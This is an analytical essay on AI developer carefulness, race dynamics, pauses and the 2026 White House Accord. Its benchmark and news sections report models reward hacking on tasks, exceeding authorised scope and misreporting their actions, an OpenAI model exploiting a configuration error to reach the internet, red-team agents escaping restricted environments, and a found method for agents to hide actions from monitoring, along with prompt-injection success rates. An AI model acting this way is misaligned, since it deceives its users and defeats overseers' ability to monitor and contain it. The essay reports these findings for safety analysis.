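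If we leave out "information sharing" and average the letter grades in the other five areas, only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud change places, and they were almost tied already. This only partly solves the problem, because the experts needed published evidence for the other areas too. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company does little or just doesn't disclose what it does, and that it can't verify what companies report. It also couldn't assess how much each company spends on protecting its model weights, which matters a great deal if a careless rival might steal them.

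Companies are also hard to compare across countries, because Chinese companies work under national rules that cover some matters American companies address in voluntary policies. The institute gave its experts a summary of those rules so that they wouldn't mark Chinese companies down just for publishing less. It still attributes the ratings of several Chinese companies largely to their regulatory environment rather than to their own leadership on safety. Mistral, the French company in last place, objected in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models.

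The overall score also covers much more than how careful a company is about catastrophe. Companies gain or lose credit for watermarking, user privacy and their policies on military use. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Someone who thinks such a ban is unwise would not call a company careless for refusing to endorse it.

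Existential safety is the area closest to carefulness as defined here. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ for it, Google DeepMind got a D, and everyone else got an F. The leaders still did better than the rest, but not by much. The experts called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". The main conclusion may be that every possible winner is dangerous, in which case the average risk matters more than who is ahead.

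Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what their policies say. They also scored only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Even a careless company could easily keep many of the commitments, because the policies say that it "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". Some companies judge a risk against what their rivals have already released, so one company's lower standards could become an excuse for the others. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened their pledges to pause.

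A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its carefulness than its written statements. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Losing the contract was a real cost, but it is stronger evidence of the company's aims than of how it guards against accidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was later asked about the model's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children, and conceded that he didn't know how the military had used it. Even a company that refuses a contract on principle may have little control over what its customers do.

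### How the models themselves behave

Testing models avoids some of the problems with documents. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, reports independent tests of many developers' models, including one for "reward hacking", in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The reward hacking test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

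| Developer | Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, which fits the ratings based mainly on documents. But OpenAI ranked ahead of Anthropic, and Google DeepMind had models near both ends of the table. The gap between those models was larger than the gap between xAI's model and any of Anthropic's. A single figure for each developer would hide this variation, and comparing companies by testing one model from each could give very different results depending on the models chosen.

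Gray Swan also tested the models by hiding malicious instructions in material they had to process, and the order changed again. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind.

Good results on these tests may reflect skill as much as care, because a capable developer may be better at training its models to do what it wants. Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, since customers dislike agents that pretend to have finished a job. A low cheating rate is therefore weak evidence that a developer cares about rare catastrophes.

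Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that models from two highly rated developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also acted outside their authorised scope during tests in 2026. This complicates any ranking of developers by carefulness.

### Followers four months behind

Even if the most careful developer stays ahead, others may soon match its capabilities. Edwards and Emberson's estimate implies that if a frontier developer spent four months on extra tests, a comparable model could be free to download by the time it finished. The lag in a single field, such as hacking, may be longer or shorter than this general estimate.

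An invented example shows why the followers matter. Suppose a leader has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and five followers who reach the same capability soon afterwards each have an independent 15 percent chance. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 58 percent. If the leader were as dangerous as the followers, it would be 62 percent, only about 4 percentage points higher. If the followers were as careful as the leader, it would fall to 26 percent.

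If the followers never caught up, who leads would matter far more, since the risk would be 5 percent with the careful leader and 15 percent with the careless one. A careful leader could also use the four months to help the world prepare, for instance by finding flaws in important software and getting people to fix them. This could lower every follower's probability of catastrophe. The example leaves this out, so it understates the value of a careful leader that uses its lead well.

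The four developers with open-weight models in the index rank fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth for safety. In iAfrica's account of Gray Swan's tests, open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and the Chinese company Moonshot were among the worst for cheating. Attackers using hidden instructions succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attempts 94.3 percent of the time.

These results cover the models as their developers released them, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to weaken its safeguards. Any account of who is following the leaders should therefore include the people who use open-weight models.

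A policy that made Anthropic or OpenAI slightly safer would do less good than their safety ratings suggest if several developers with failing grades reached the same capabilities a few months later. Helping those developers adopt tests and safeguards might then do more good than widening the leader's advantage. This reasoning fails if the leader's system can do something decisive during the four-month lag, such as speeding up the leader's research so much that nobody else catches up.

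### What leaders say about the danger

Selection could also work on people, by favouring founders who underestimate the risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that in 2015, people who seriously warned that superintelligence would destroy the world met with puzzled looks and little sympathy. According to the supplement, none of the people who thought it might be very hard to make such a system safe founded OpenAI. It says the founders of the AI companies had heard the arguments and still convinced themselves that building superintelligence would be all right.

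The argument doesn't require founders to be unusually reckless, and the supplement denies that they are. As in the unilateralist's curse, anyone who starts an ambitious company is likely to overestimate its chances, because people with gloomier estimates tend not to try. In most industries, founders' mistakes mainly hurt investors.

Several leaders have nevertheless described the danger in strong terms. The quotations and estimates in this table come from the same supplement.

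| Person | Position | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | A 10 to 25 percent chance that things go catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team | Has left that post | A "p(doom)" above 10 percent and below 90 percent |
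| Sam Altman | Co-founder of OpenAI | Before OpenAI began, called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons; said in 2025 that it would most likely be good |

These people answered different questions, so ranking them by their numbers would be misleading. Legg estimated the chance of extinction soon after a particular milestone, while Amodei's estimate also covers disasters that some people would survive.

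For comparison, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Amodei's whole range is at or above 10 percent, and so is most of Legg's. So leading companies have not simply chosen leaders who deny the danger.

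The survey covered people at both companies and universities, so these figures don't show whether employees of frontier developers worry more or less than outsiders. Rendall and colleagues cite the same survey for its forecasts. Respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming people on nearly all tasks by 2047, and more than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would then become more than ten times faster within five years. Researchers who expect such rapid change may worry more about it, and may also be keener to work at the companies they expect to cause it.

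If both groups answered the same survey question and company researchers gave lower estimates of the risk, the reason would still be unclear. People who thought the risk was high might have refused to join the companies, or employees might have come to believe what suited them. As with the effect of power on leaders, researchers could separate these explanations only by following the same people over time.

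Developers' stated concern about AI risk is a poor guide to how carefully they act. Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI, yet the Future of Life Institute's experts found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Mistral's low rating does match its leaders' stated views, since they consistently play down the risks of frontier AI.

Talk of danger can also help a company. *Making Sense of the Death Race* notes that an executive in 2015 could win attention and tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world. It suggests that many who did so never truly imagined the disaster they described. This may be true, but it is nearly impossible to test. If founders who deny the danger count as careless and those who admit it count as insincere, nothing a founder says could be evidence against the theory.

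Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The low end of Amodei's range is 10,000 times that limit. Someone who accepts such a risk may be indifferent to it, or may believe the alternative is worse.

Suppose the head of a new company thinks its AI would have a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and its rivals' AI a 40 percent chance. If the company has a one-in-three chance of being first, its entry lowers the overall risk from 40 to 35 percent. But if the extra competition raises everyone's probability by 5 percentage points, including the company's own, the benefit disappears. If the increase is larger, the company's entry raises the overall risk, even if its leader is honest about the danger and right that the company is safer than its rivals.

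Musk has given a simpler reason for joining. He said he had been delaying until he realised that AI was coming whether he took part or not, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This resembles the excuse that made volunteers more willing to sacrifice mice, but a founder with billions of dollars can speed up the whole field.

A few prominent people seem less troubled by the prospect of AI replacing humans. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, argued with Musk over whether it would matter if machines replaced people, and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans weren't the final form of intelligent life. Someone with such views about which futures are good could still be a careful engineer. These examples show that some influential people in AI hold such views, but not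 how common the views are among those who now decide what frontier developers do.

### Who leaves and who stays

A company can become less careful without changing its policies if worried employees leave and less worried ones replace them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. He later pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi. Coxon left the company with the best safety rating, so worried employees don't always move from careless developers to careful ones.

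Dismissals, like resignations, can make a company less careful by removing experienced safety staff, whatever its managers intend. According to Zvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 without giving the public a good explanation. Without knowing the reasons, we can't tell whether they were fired because of their concerns.

Some people who leave go on to start competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence Inc. after he left OpenAI. The old company may become less careful while the field gains a more careful developer, but the added competition may also push everyone to move faster. Anthropic became one of the leading developers, so people who leave a company over safety can still influence how powerful AI is developed.

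Publicly known resignations over safety are a poor measure of how many people leave for that reason. People may give a polite reason for leaving, or none, and some companies discourage former staff from criticising them. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company publicly. A company that silences people who leave can appear to have fewer worried employees than one that lets them speak.

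The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is evidence that many seriously concerned people have stayed at AI firms. More than 1,100 employees of these firms signed it, far more than the handful whose departures are described here.

The letter doesn't show that worried people are as common as they would be without selection. Signing a letter is much easier than quitting, particularly with a thousand others, and it may attract people with only moderate concerns. The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without the size of the workforce. The 1,100 signatures would be 5.5 percent of the staff if the firms together employed 20,000 people, and 22 percent if they employed 5,000. A breakdown by company would be better evidence about selection, because the important question is whether concerned people make up a smaller share of the staff at the developers most likely to win.

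Their influence also depends on who makes the final decision. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic had documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Even if hundreds of a company's employees would delay a dangerous model, the company may still release it on time if none of them has the authority to stop it.

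## What happens when a careful developer holds back

Developers that call their own technology dangerous often say that if they stopped building it, less careful rivals would take the lead. This is the most common practical use of the selection argument. Holding back means slowing, pausing or leaving frontier work while rivals remain free to continue. Whether it raises the risk depends mainly on what those rivals do next.

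### The case for staying at the frontier

Karnofsky compares AI development to a race through a minefield in which one mine is enough to endanger everyone. A developer that hurries may set one off, but if it moves too slowly, somebody less cautious may do so instead. He hopes cautious companies and governments will always have enough combined power to contain incautious ones, by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by limiting the damage. He thinks that if the cautious ones gave up AI altogether, the incautious ones would probably end up with the more powerful systems.

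In this account, a cautious developer's lead helps only if the developer uses it to do safety research, show others how dangerous the systems are, strike deals with rivals, and deploy safe systems. Those systems can, for example, find security flaws before dangerous systems exploit them. Karnofsky doubts that the market will reward enough of this. He expects trouble even if safety adds only about 10 percent to the work, because so many developers could skip it.

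Anthropic applies similar reasoning to itself. In the constitution for its Claude models, it calls its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. In 2023 the company argued that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in highly capable models, so researchers need such models to study them.

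The need for access to advanced models for safety research is a weak reason to race, because researchers can also study a rival's models by agreement, as some outside evaluators do. The worry that a less careful developer will take the lead is harder to answer.

### What leaving or slowing does to the risk

In the running example, developers A, B and C have catastrophe probabilities of 5, 15 and 40 percent and relative speeds of 1, 1.25 and 1.5. If A leaves, B's chance of being first rises from 33 to 45 percent and C's from 40 to 55 percent, which raises the overall risk of catastrophe from 22.3 to 28.6 percent.

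This assumes that B and C carry on as before. If A's exit led both to cut their catastrophe probabilities by more than about 22 percent, to below 11.7 percent for B and 31.2 percent for C, the overall risk would fall. The dispute about whether careful developers should stay at the frontier is largely about whether rivals would respond this strongly.

If a careful developer, A, holds back, the other developers might become more careful, because with one fewer competitor each has less reason to cut corners. But they might also become less careful, since customers and regulators could no longer compare them with A, and A would no longer produce safety research for them to copy.

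A's exit could also help by delaying the technology. Suppose each developer's chance of finishing in a given month is proportional to its speed, and the first of the three would finish in three years on average. Without A, the average would be about 4.1 years. The extra time would make up for A's absence only if safety research lowered B's and C's catastrophe probabilities by about 20 percent a year (for C, from 40 to 32 percent in the first year). There might be no delay if B and C hired A's staff and bought its chips.

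A careful developer that is ahead has a stronger case for staying. If A's speed were 2, its exit would raise the risk from 18.7 to 28.6 percent, and B and C would have to cut their probabilities by about 35 percent to compensate. The developers with the best safety ratings were at or near the front in 2026, so this argument applies better to them than to a careful company far behind.

Most developers that hold back slow down or pause instead of leaving.

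| Change | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 22.3% |
| A leaves | 28.6% |
| A slows by a quarter | 23.6% |
| A slows by a quarter and its own catastrophe probability falls to zero | 22.5% |
| A stops for six weeks of a three-year race | 22.5% |
| C slows by a quarter | 20.4% |

Even if slowing by a quarter made A perfectly safe, the overall risk would rise slightly, because A had little danger left to remove and would lose ground to much more dangerous rivals. The same slowdown by C would lower the risk even if C did nothing useful with the time. On the selection argument, then, the developers most willing to slow down may be the ones whose slowing does the least good.

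A short pause, however, adds little risk. If A stopped for six weeks, B and C would have to lower their catastrophe probabilities by only about 1 percent (for C, from 40 percent to 39.7 percent) to make up for it. An argument against leaving the field is therefore a poor argument against a brief delay, unless the race is so close and so decisive that a few weeks determine the winner.

### A model of one laboratory's restraint

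Gan calculates how rivals would respond in a model with three identical laboratories. The model covers the period between an AI that automates the engineering side of machine learning and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a constant share of its computing power to devote to capabilities research, uses 5 percent for safety research, and serves customers with the rest.

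Delay lets safety knowledge grow before the most dangerous systems arrive. Write *V* for the fall in total hazard if all *N* laboratories took one more month. (Total hazard, *H*, is the danger added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).) If only one of them takes the extra month, the hazard falls by *V*/*N*. The month costs that laboratory *r*, because it receives its profits later, and also reduces its chance of winning the commercial prize. The laboratory accepts the delay if:

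*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*

Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning it. Multiplying by *N* gives:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

If *r* = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, three racing laboratories accept another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083. If a common rule delays all three together, none of them loses any chance of winning and the whole reduction in hazard counts, so *V* only needs to exceed *r*, which is 0.0025.

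In Gan's main case, racing laboratories put half their computing power into capabilities, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint profits, they put in 0.06 percent, take 69 months and run a 6 percent risk.

Gan then holds one laboratory to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one is restrained | Risk if all three keep the same limit | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
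|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One laboratory's restraint therefore lowers the risk, but by less than a third as much as a common rule would. Most of that reduction comes from the restrained laboratory itself. In the first row, the risk would have fallen from 75 to about 61 percent even if the rivals had stayed at 50 percent. Only the last 4 points come from the rivals slowing down.

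In the running example, by contrast, A's exit raises the risk. The two results differ because Gan counts the danger from every laboratory's work, so the danger falls by a third when one laboratory nearly stops. The formula for overall risk counts only the developer that comes first, so when A leaves, a more dangerous developer takes its place. If followers can cause a catastrophe as easily as the leader, Gan's treatment is more accurate.

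But his laboratories are identical, so the model contains no selection effect. A careful laboratory would remove less danger by holding back than one of these identical laboratories would. If it accounted for only a tenth of the total hazard, and its rivals became safer by the same proportion as in the first row, the risk would fall only to about 67 percent.

Whether rivals slow down or speed up also depends on what they stand to win. Gan finds that when one laboratory slows slightly, the others slow too if Π/*B* is above *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is below, where Π is the prize, *B* is what each laboratory is worth without it, and *N* is the number of laboratories. With two laboratories, the rival always slows. With three, the rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times *B*, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times *B*. Gan's main case lies exactly on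 the boundary, so rivals don't react to slight restraint and slow down only when the restraint is large.

### If every laboratory published its findings

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows the race as much as a common rule, and it requires no legal limit on research. If every laboratory published its findings on capabilities immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier. No laboratory could get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's systems, so the laboratory would have to take into account all the danger its work added.

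Any departure from that ideal brings back part of the reason to race. A laboratory that delays publishing has a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private can profit from it. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read everything too. Bostrom's earlier warning still applies to partial openness, which can narrow the gap between competitors while leaving them something to race for. If a careful developer were the only one to publish, it would help the careless ones catch up.

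### Where the numbers come from

Gan calls the results illustrative. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the three companies come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capabilities, and chooses κ so that the model reproduces this. The model therefore shows what would follow if companies raced that hard for these reasons, not how hard real companies race.

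Gan's results depend heavily on how dangerous racing is assumed to be. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, a benefit of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the assumed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the laboratories race as hard as Gan assumes. He notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although the researchers weren't asked to assume a race at full speed.

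### What the critics say

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the argument for staying ahead when governments use it. He criticizes a strategy Amodei has supported, in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict rivals' access to chips. Tegmark thinks this virtually guarantees that China will race as well and that both sides will cut corners. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because he thinks people are closer to building artificial general intelligence than to controlling it, so both sides would lose no matter who finished first.

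His conclusion follows if the danger is high enough. Suppose A, B and C had catastrophe probabilities of 90, 95 and 98 percent. If A left, the overall risk would rise only from 94.9 to 96.6 percent, and B and C could offset this by lowering their probabilities by only about 2 percent. The argument for staying at the frontier therefore holds only if the danger is moderate, with AI dangerous enough for care to matter but careful developers much safer than careless ones.

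In reply to the objection that China might continue even if the United States stopped, Tegmark argues that each government has a selfish reason to ban uncontrollable AI at home, just as each regulates drugs and aircraft to protect its own people. Companies could still sell AI tools that met national safety standards. Once both countries had such standards, they would share an interest in making everyone else adopt them.

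This argument depends on governments believing the danger is that high, and a government that put the risk at 5 percent might still prefer to race. Some people also fear permanent dictatorship under a rival more than they fear losing control of AI. Tegmark answers that they still shouldn't build a system nobody can control, since it wouldn't protect them from either outcome. That answer should persuade them only if they accept that control will fail.

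The philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner gains, and neglect alternatives such as international cooperation. Their doubt about the winner's gains is a particular problem for Karnofsky's hope of containment. If winning doesn't let a developer dominate its rivals, a careful winner may not be able to stop a careless developer that is a few months behind.

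Critics also accuse careful developers of creating the race they now say they can't leave. OpenAI and Anthropic each brought money and talent into the field and gave their rivals another competitor to beat.

The events of 2022 support both sides. Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready that year but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and other companies rushed to respond. Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent the rush, as defenders of staying at the frontier would expect. But critics would point out that OpenAI, which set off the rush, had also begun with warnings about safety.

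In the running example, A's entry would shorten the expected race from 4.1 years to 3. It would raise the overall risk if the extra competition added more than 6.3 percentage points to everyone's probability of catastrophe. We can't measure how much competition Anthropic added in reality, because we can't observe how AI would have developed without it.

### When the feared rival disappears

Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. He learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, and he left the laboratory at Los Alamos at the end of the year. The work continued without him, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan in August.

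His exit shows how little one person's departure can affect a large project. It was also very unlikely to influence anyone, because security officials told him not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues. A company that publicly stopped frontier work would have a much better chance of changing what others do.

Rotblat was also unusual in leaving when his reason for joining disappeared. In a 1985 essay he recalled that many colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, and others because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan. People who join a dangerous project to beat a worse rival may find other reasons to stay once that rival is gone. An AI developer that justifies its work in the same way would be more convincing if it said in advance what evidence about its rivals would lead it to stop.

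The comparison is limited because the only feared competitor had already dropped out when Rotblat left, so nobody less careful stood to take the lead. His case therefore doesn't show what harm leaving could do while such a competitor is still active.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, originally included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version dropped this pledge in February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

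According to the exit calculation, this is what a careful developer should do if its rivals won't respond. But under the new condition, the pledge no longer applies in a close race, and in several of the race models that is when competitors have the most reason to cut corners. If every developer adopted the same condition and none had a significant lead, none would pause, even if all would prefer to stop together. A promise to pause if named rivals also pause would protect a developer just as well against losing ground, and would give those rivals a reason to stop.

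The developer also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. It has a commercial reason to decide that it isn't.

### What rivals did during the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler noted that the comparison was imperfect because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

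On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow its progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

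During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems before restarting. The pause therefore probably made OpenAI's own work safer, which matters more for a developer whose model has just escaped than for A in the example. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

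During the pause, OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and didn't always report its actions accurately. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the day the news came out (吕, 2026, *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*).

OpenAI gave up less than the headlines suggested when it withheld Astra. *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026) reports that the company launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI said nearly matched Astra at coding and using computers for a fifth of the price. *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (Origo, 2026) points out that OpenAI could also use Astra as a base for further training. Withholding a model from the public does little to slow the race if its developer can still use it to build the next one.

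Other companies kept releasing products. In early October, Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google announced a workplace agent. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* concluded that this "did not look like a pause". Google and Meta also released strong new models that month.

These releases are weak evidence about how rivals respond to restraint. A company takes months to prepare a model, so one that appears the same week as a rival's pause was almost certainly coming anyway. The releases show that competitors didn't stop, but not whether they sped up or slowed down. That would require knowing how much computing power each put into training before and after the pause, which companies don't publish.

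According to etnet's *彭博經濟研究：OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本* (2026), Bloomberg analysts warned that repeated delays would hurt OpenAI because customers could already choose comparable models. OpenAI said that its pause had hurt its competitive position. Yet after an 11-day pause and a shelved model, it was still among the leaders in November, which fits the calculation for a short stop.

On 30 November Anthropic in turn delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

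Anthropic's delay is closer to deliberate restraint than OpenAI's emergency stop. Anthropic had at most a narrow lead at the time and had dropped its pledge only nine months earlier. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged they would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

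OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and common standards so that companies that spend longer on testing don't lose out to faster ones. By early December it was too soon to know whether any competitor would change its training plans because of Anthropic's delay.

Amodei also suggested that Congress consider requiring all developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). That is at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic imposed on itself. The gap is roughly what one would expect from a company that wants to slow down but fears doing it alone.

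Employees describe the same problem in their statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole frontier together.

### Merging, sharing the prize and common rules

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for developers to cooperate. It helps if developers trust one another, gain a lot if all cooperate, and lose a lot if none do. It also helps if a developer that holds back loses little when others don't, and if those others gain little by exploiting its restraint. A developer that pauses briefly loses little if others carry on, but one that leaves the field loses a lot. Joint arrangements can improve several of these conditions at once.

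The table applies some of them to the running example. It assumes that merged developers add their speeds together.

| Arrangement | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| None | 22.3% |
| A and B merge and keep A's catastrophe probability | 19.0% |
| A and B merge and keep B's | 25.0% |
| A and C merge and keep A's | 8.3% |
| A and C merge and keep C's | 31.7% |
| All three halve their speed | 22.3%, with more time for safety research |
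| A and B halve their speed and C doesn't | 27.4% |
| A safety standard brings C's speed and catastrophe probability to B's level | 12.1% |

A merger helps only if the merged developer keeps the careful side's standards. A and B together would have to keep their catastrophe probability below about 10.6 percent to lower the overall risk. A merger between A and C could do far more good or far more harm, depending on who ends up in charge. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised something similar to a merger. If a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. Such a promise is hard to enforce, because OpenAI would decide whether the other project qualified, and developers tend to think they are the careful ones. Competition law and the danger of concentrating power also count against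 mergers.

Developers could instead agree to share the winnings. Suppose the three laboratories in Gan's model agreed to divide half of the prize equally, whoever won it. The part reserved for the winner would fall from 50 to 25 percent of the industry's value, and Gan calculates that a prize of that size lowers the risk from 75 to 49 percent. The laboratories would still compete, but losing would cost them less. The agreement would not restrain a developer that wants power more than money.

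A shared speed limit doesn't change anyone's chance of being first, so a careful developer can accept it without giving anyone else the lead. But if C ignores the limit, the result is almost as bad as if A had left the race. Unlike a speed limit, a minimum safety standard slows only careless developers, because careful ones already meet it. It removes much of the reward for carelessness, provided inspectors can tell whether C has become safer.

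Even if a rule could delay the end of Gan's period by no more than 12 months, the best common limit would still lower the risk from 75 to 47 percent. Companies that negotiated such a limit among themselves might break competition law, which is one reason to have a government set it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, appoint an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not address how fast companies may develop AI.

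Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. The accord could still reduce the danger if it led to more safety work. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent, even though the laboratories respond by racing faster. The risk falls less when one laboratory almost stops its research. But the accord doesn't require laboratories to do more safety work, so this result is an estimate of what such work might do and not a prediction about the accord.

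Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

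The accord's signatories include xAI and Meta, whose safety ratings are well below the leaders', so it covers some of the developers that most worry a careful company. But Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not sign. Amodei wants a law because he thinks nothing else will make everyone comply. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls his plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. Exempting small, specialised models would answer much of this objection. Exempting every small company would be riskier, because a careless one could then approach the frontier without meeting the standards that slow its rivals.

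The accord also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. A careful developer that would slow down if its rivals did the same therefore can't use the audits to check whether they have slowed down.

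## Restricted access to powerful capabilities in practice, 2025 and 2026

A developer can withhold one dangerous capability while continuing to sell and improve the model that has it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each began a major release by giving only a limited group access to a model or its strongest functions. Anthropic and OpenAI were mainly worried about hacking. Their models are general and also write software, analyse documents and help with research, so the companies withheld only one or two of many capabilities from the public. Biological design models are narrow, and their developers have tried other kinds of limits.

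### How a developer restricts one capability

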